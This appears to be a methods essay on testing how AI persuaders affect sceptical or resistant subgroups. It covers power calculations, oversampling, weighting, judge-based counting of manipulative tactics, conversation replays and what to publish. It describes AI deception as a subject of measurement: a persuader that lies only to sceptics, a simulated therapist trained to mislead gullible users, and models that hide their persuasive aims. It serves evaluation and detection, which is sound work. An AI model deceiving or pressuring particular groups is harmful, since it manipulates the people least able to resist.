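The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that the smallest groups cause most of the uncertainty in a comparison between groups. If a test splits 2,000 people evenly between two conditions and 10% are resistant, each condition has 100 resistant people and 900 others. The two groups of 100 account for 90% of the variance of the estimated difference in how much the AI persuades resistant people and others, so recruiting another thousand people who aren't resistant would barely reduce that variance.

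The required sample size also depends on the pattern of effects. If an AI moved half of the recipients by 14 points and the other half not at all, the difference between the halves would be twice the average effect, and 144 people would be enough to detect it. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* calls such an effect "fully attenuated" in the second half. If resistant people move only somewhat less than others, the effect is "partially attenuated" and a test needs many more people.

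The adaptation example has an even more favourable pattern, because the gain from the profile is 6 points among resistant people and −1 among the rest. With a fifth of the sample resistant, researchers could detect this 7-point difference with 900 people, divided between the two persuasive conversations. Detecting the 0.4-point change in the average would take 44,100. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore run a much larger test, find no benefit from personalisation, and miss the difference between the groups.

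### What happens when the test is too small

A test with 144 people would have only a 10% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference between two groups of equal size. If it did find a significant difference, the estimate would be about 12 points on average, because only a large overestimate can reach significance in such a small sample. If it found no significant difference, someone might conclude that the AI affects sceptics and other people equally. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can give "a false sense of consistency".

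Researchers can make this mistake even when they plan carefully. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* describes a planned trial of an infertility treatment with about 860 participants, enough to detect an average improvement of 10 percentage points. According to the plan, the same sample can detect a 10-point difference in effect between two groups of patients. By the arithmetic above, detecting that difference would take about 3,400 people, and the chance of doing so with 860 is only about 30%.

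A small pilot study is a poor way to choose the sample size. With 100 people, the estimated difference between two equal groups would have a standard error of 6 points, so the pilot couldn't distinguish a difference of zero from one of 10. In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with the effect when everything works as intended, then considering how many people won't respond at all and how much weaker the effect will be among the rest. By default, they would assume that half of people don't respond and that the others respond half as much on average, so a hoped-for effect of 20 points becomes 5. The method suits persuasion tests because it makes researchers think about resistant people before recruiting anyone.

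### Recruiting more resistant people

The cheapest way to improve the test is to recruit a larger share of resistant people than a random sample would contain. If half of the sample is resistant, detecting the 3.5-point difference takes 2,304 conversations instead of 6,400. Researchers would have to survey about 11,500 people to find the 1,152 resistant ones, but a short survey costs much less than a long conversation. At 50p per survey and £4 per conversation, the total falls from £28,800 to about £15,000.

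The researchers then have to weight each group by its share of the population when they calculate the average. Suppose the effects are 2 points among resistant people and 10 among everyone else. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, the plain average is 6. But if only 10% of the population is resistant, the population average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.2. Imai and Ratkovic's method for finding differences between people can include such weights.

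The drawback is a less precise average. With 2,304 people, its standard error would be about 0.80 points, compared with 0.63 points for an ordinary random sample. The design still seems worthwhile, since the average would be precise enough for most purposes.

The weights also require an estimate of how common resistance is in the population. Researchers can't get this from an online panel, so they would need to ask the same questions in a high-quality national survey.

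Most tests should leave three-way questions, such as whether a disclosure changes how well adaptation works on sceptics, for a separate experiment. Answering one means estimating the difference between two two-way comparisons like the ones above. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes the statistician Byar's calculation that the variance is four times as large for a two-way comparison and 16 times as large for a three-way one.

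### Measuring how the persuader behaves

Measuring the effects on each group can't reveal a persuader like D, which told falsehoods only to sceptics. The test also has to measure the persuader's conduct towards each group separately.

| Conduct | What to count |
|---|---|
| False claims | Number per conversation, and share of all checkable claims |
| Pressure | Replies that use commands, guilt, fear or false urgency |
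| Concealed intent | False claims to be neutral, and denials when the person asks about the aim |
| Persistence | Further attempts to persuade after the person refuses |

A test should report both the share of an AI's claims that are false and the number of false claims each person hears. If an AI makes 20 claims to a trusting person and 40 to a sceptic, and a tenth are false each time, its accuracy is the same but the sceptic hears four false claims rather than two.

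Concealment is harder to measure, because few people ask a chatbot what it is trying to do, and those who ask are probably already suspicious. Researchers can't tell every participant to ask without warning them all. They could instead take copies of finished conversations, add the question at the end and see how the model answers.

Measures of persistence have a similar problem, because reactant people, who hate pressure, will refuse more often and give the AI more chances to persist. Researchers should therefore report both how often the AI persisted per refusal and how many times it persisted in total in each group. An AI that persists after every refusal applies the same rule to everyone, but it puts more pressure on reactant people.

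An AI judge can do most of the counting of manipulative tactics if people check its work. Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label these tactics in some difficult replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed more with the AI judge (0.15) than with untrained people (−0.05), but not much with either.

Errors like these matter more if they differ between groups. For example, a judge might mistake a firm answer to an objection for pressure. Because sceptics object more, the AI would then seem to pressure them more than it did. Experts should therefore check conversations from every group, without being told which group or condition each came from. They still need to read the recipient's messages, since exploitation is often impossible to recognise without them.

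Small groups also limit what researchers can say about rare misconduct. If they read 180 conversations with resistant people and find no threats, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%. Harm to a rare group can be even harder to see in a general sample. For example, training taught a simulated therapist to mislead the gullible 2% of its users.

### Comparing conversations that people steer

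Sceptics get different replies partly because they say different things. Suppose an AI uses pressure in 30% of its answers to objections and 10% of its other replies, whoever it is talking to. If sceptics object in 60% of their messages and other people in 20%, then

pressure on sceptics = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

pressure on others = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

The AI treats the same message in the same way whoever sends it, yet sceptics experience over 50% more pressure. Both the total pressure people experience and the rates for each kind of message are worth reporting, because the rates help to explain why the totals differ.

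Correcting statistically for the number of objections can mislead, because a pushy chatbot provokes objections and the correction would remove some of the effect of its pushiness. There are better ways to find out whether the model treats sceptics differently.

One is to use the random assignment. Researchers can compare the pressure on sceptics from the model with a profile and from the model without one, then make the same comparison for other people:

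targeting = (sceptics with profile − sceptics without) − (others with profile − others without)

If the rates are 30% and 22% for sceptics and 13% and 14% for others, targeting is 8 − (−1), or 9 percentage points. Because people were randomly assigned to a model, this is a fair estimate of what the profile did, including any effects of people's reactions to the model's earlier replies. It doesn't include differences the model would show without a profile.

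Researchers can also replay real conversations. Before the treatment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* began, the researchers fed participants' earlier conversations to the model to see how often it would bring up basic income. A test of targeting could use two copies of each conversation, identical except that the model is told in one that the person distrusts AI and in the other that they trust it. Researchers could then generate a hundred replies to each copy and count the false claims.

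Replaying needs no new participants, so researchers can run enough replays to detect rare conduct. If the model infers distrust from how people write, researchers can also reword a message while keeping its objection. For example, "I doubt that figure is right" and "You bots make everything up, including that figure" raise the same doubt in different tones. The main limitation is that each replay covers only one reply. Researchers can't continue with the rest of the old conversation because the person might have answered the new reply differently.

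### What to publish

The main results table should give the effect on each group, with its uncertainty. Suppose researchers run the adaptation example with 600 resistant people and 600 others, and split each group equally among the three conditions. The table shows the estimates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Effect without profile | Effect with profile | Gain from profile |
|---|---|---|---|
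| Other people | 10 (7.1 to 12.9) | 9 (6.1 to 11.9) | −1 (−3.9 to 1.9) |
| Resistant people | 2 (−0.9 to 4.9) | 8 (5.1 to 10.9) | 6 (3.1 to 8.9) |
| Weighted average | 8.4 (6.0 to 10.8) | 8.8 (6.4 to 11.2) | 0.4 (−2.0 to 2.8) |

The difference between the two gains shows whether the profile matters more for resistant people. It is 7 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.2. The AI without a profile may still affect resistant people, since the data in the first column are compatible with an effect of almost 5 points.

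The developer should also publish the number of people, the average rating and the standard deviation for each group in each condition. Other researchers can then calculate comparisons that the developer left out. Akbulut and colleagues published the counts behind their percentages, so readers can compare opponents with other people in their test.

A report should also name the worst-affected group, but researchers have to decide beforehand what "worst" means. It could be the group that the AI moved furthest, the one that heard the most falsehoods, or the one that moved away from the AI's position. They also have to allow for chance, which can inflate the largest estimate. If eight groups all have a true effect of 7 points and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5, the largest estimate will be about 9.1 on average. Hou and Fernández-Loría describe the same exaggeration in causal forests.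 The safest remedy is to measure the effect on the apparent worst group again with new people.

Dropout can hide resistance, so a test's report should give the dropout rate for every group and condition. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, the dropout rate after random assignment was 7.9% with no warning, 10.3% with a general warning, and 11.6% with a warning that also included which way the AI would argue. The researchers found that leaving out the last condition made little difference to their overall result. They reported dropout by condition, but not by people's trust in AI.

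Suppose that 20% of reactant people quit a pushy conversation and the AI moves those who stay 5 points toward its position. If it moved those who quit 10 points away, the average effect on the whole group would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, but researchers who measured only those who stayed would find 5. They can reduce this problem by asking people who quit for a final rating and paying them for it.

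### Cost, chance and misuse

The tests by Akbulut and colleagues and by Chen, Kalla and Le had far more participants than the 2,304 or even the 6,400 in the example. Developers that already run tests of this size could mostly afford to study resistant people by recruiting differently. To limit the cost, they could also run the full test only on major new models and use replayed conversations for minor updates.

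Statistical models can make better use of data from very small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a method for testing how well AI systems work for different people, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Such methods estimate a small group's result partly from patterns in other groups, which could be a weakness here because a small group of sceptics might respond in a way that nobody else does.

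Another objection is that researchers who compare enough groups will find differences by chance. Medicine has had this problem for decades. Guidelines from 2010 say researchers should plan comparisons between groups in advance and formally test the difference. Earlier reviews had found that few did. According to *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, the share of trials that reported a formal test was 13% in 1985, 43% in 1997 and 27% in 2005–2006.

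Researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, such as the effect of a profile on people who distrust AI, and treat the rest as leads. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends following up a promising difference with a new trial large enough to study that group. The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues illustrate why planning matters. The researchers chose familiarity with the issue beforehand, but also searched for differences by age, income and other traits. Only the difference by familiarity remained after correction for multiple testing.

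Privacy is a more serious concern, because a list of people who are easily angered by pressure, with records of what changed their minds, would be valuable to a scammer. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that tests divided by group can harm the people whose data they use. Researchers can reduce the risk by storing names separately from answers, deleting the link between them after payment, and carefully editing any individual transcripts before publishing them. They should also tell people afterwards that the AI had their answers, and let them withdraw their data. If an outside company runs the model, the contract should forbid it from keeping the profiles or training on them.

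Finally, published results could help people who want to manipulate sceptics. A campaign that read the example table would learn that a profile raises the effect on resistant people from 2 points to 8, and might start buying data about those people. Some campaigns could run their own tests anyway, but many couldn't afford to, so publishing the results carries a real risk.

But a manipulator would benefit mostly from the method. Developers can publish the effects and the rates of misconduct, and give the instructions, the most persuasive transcripts and the exact profiles only to regulators and vetted researchers. If they kept the group results secret too, sceptics wouldn't know that an AI can learn to persuade them, though the company that ran the test would.
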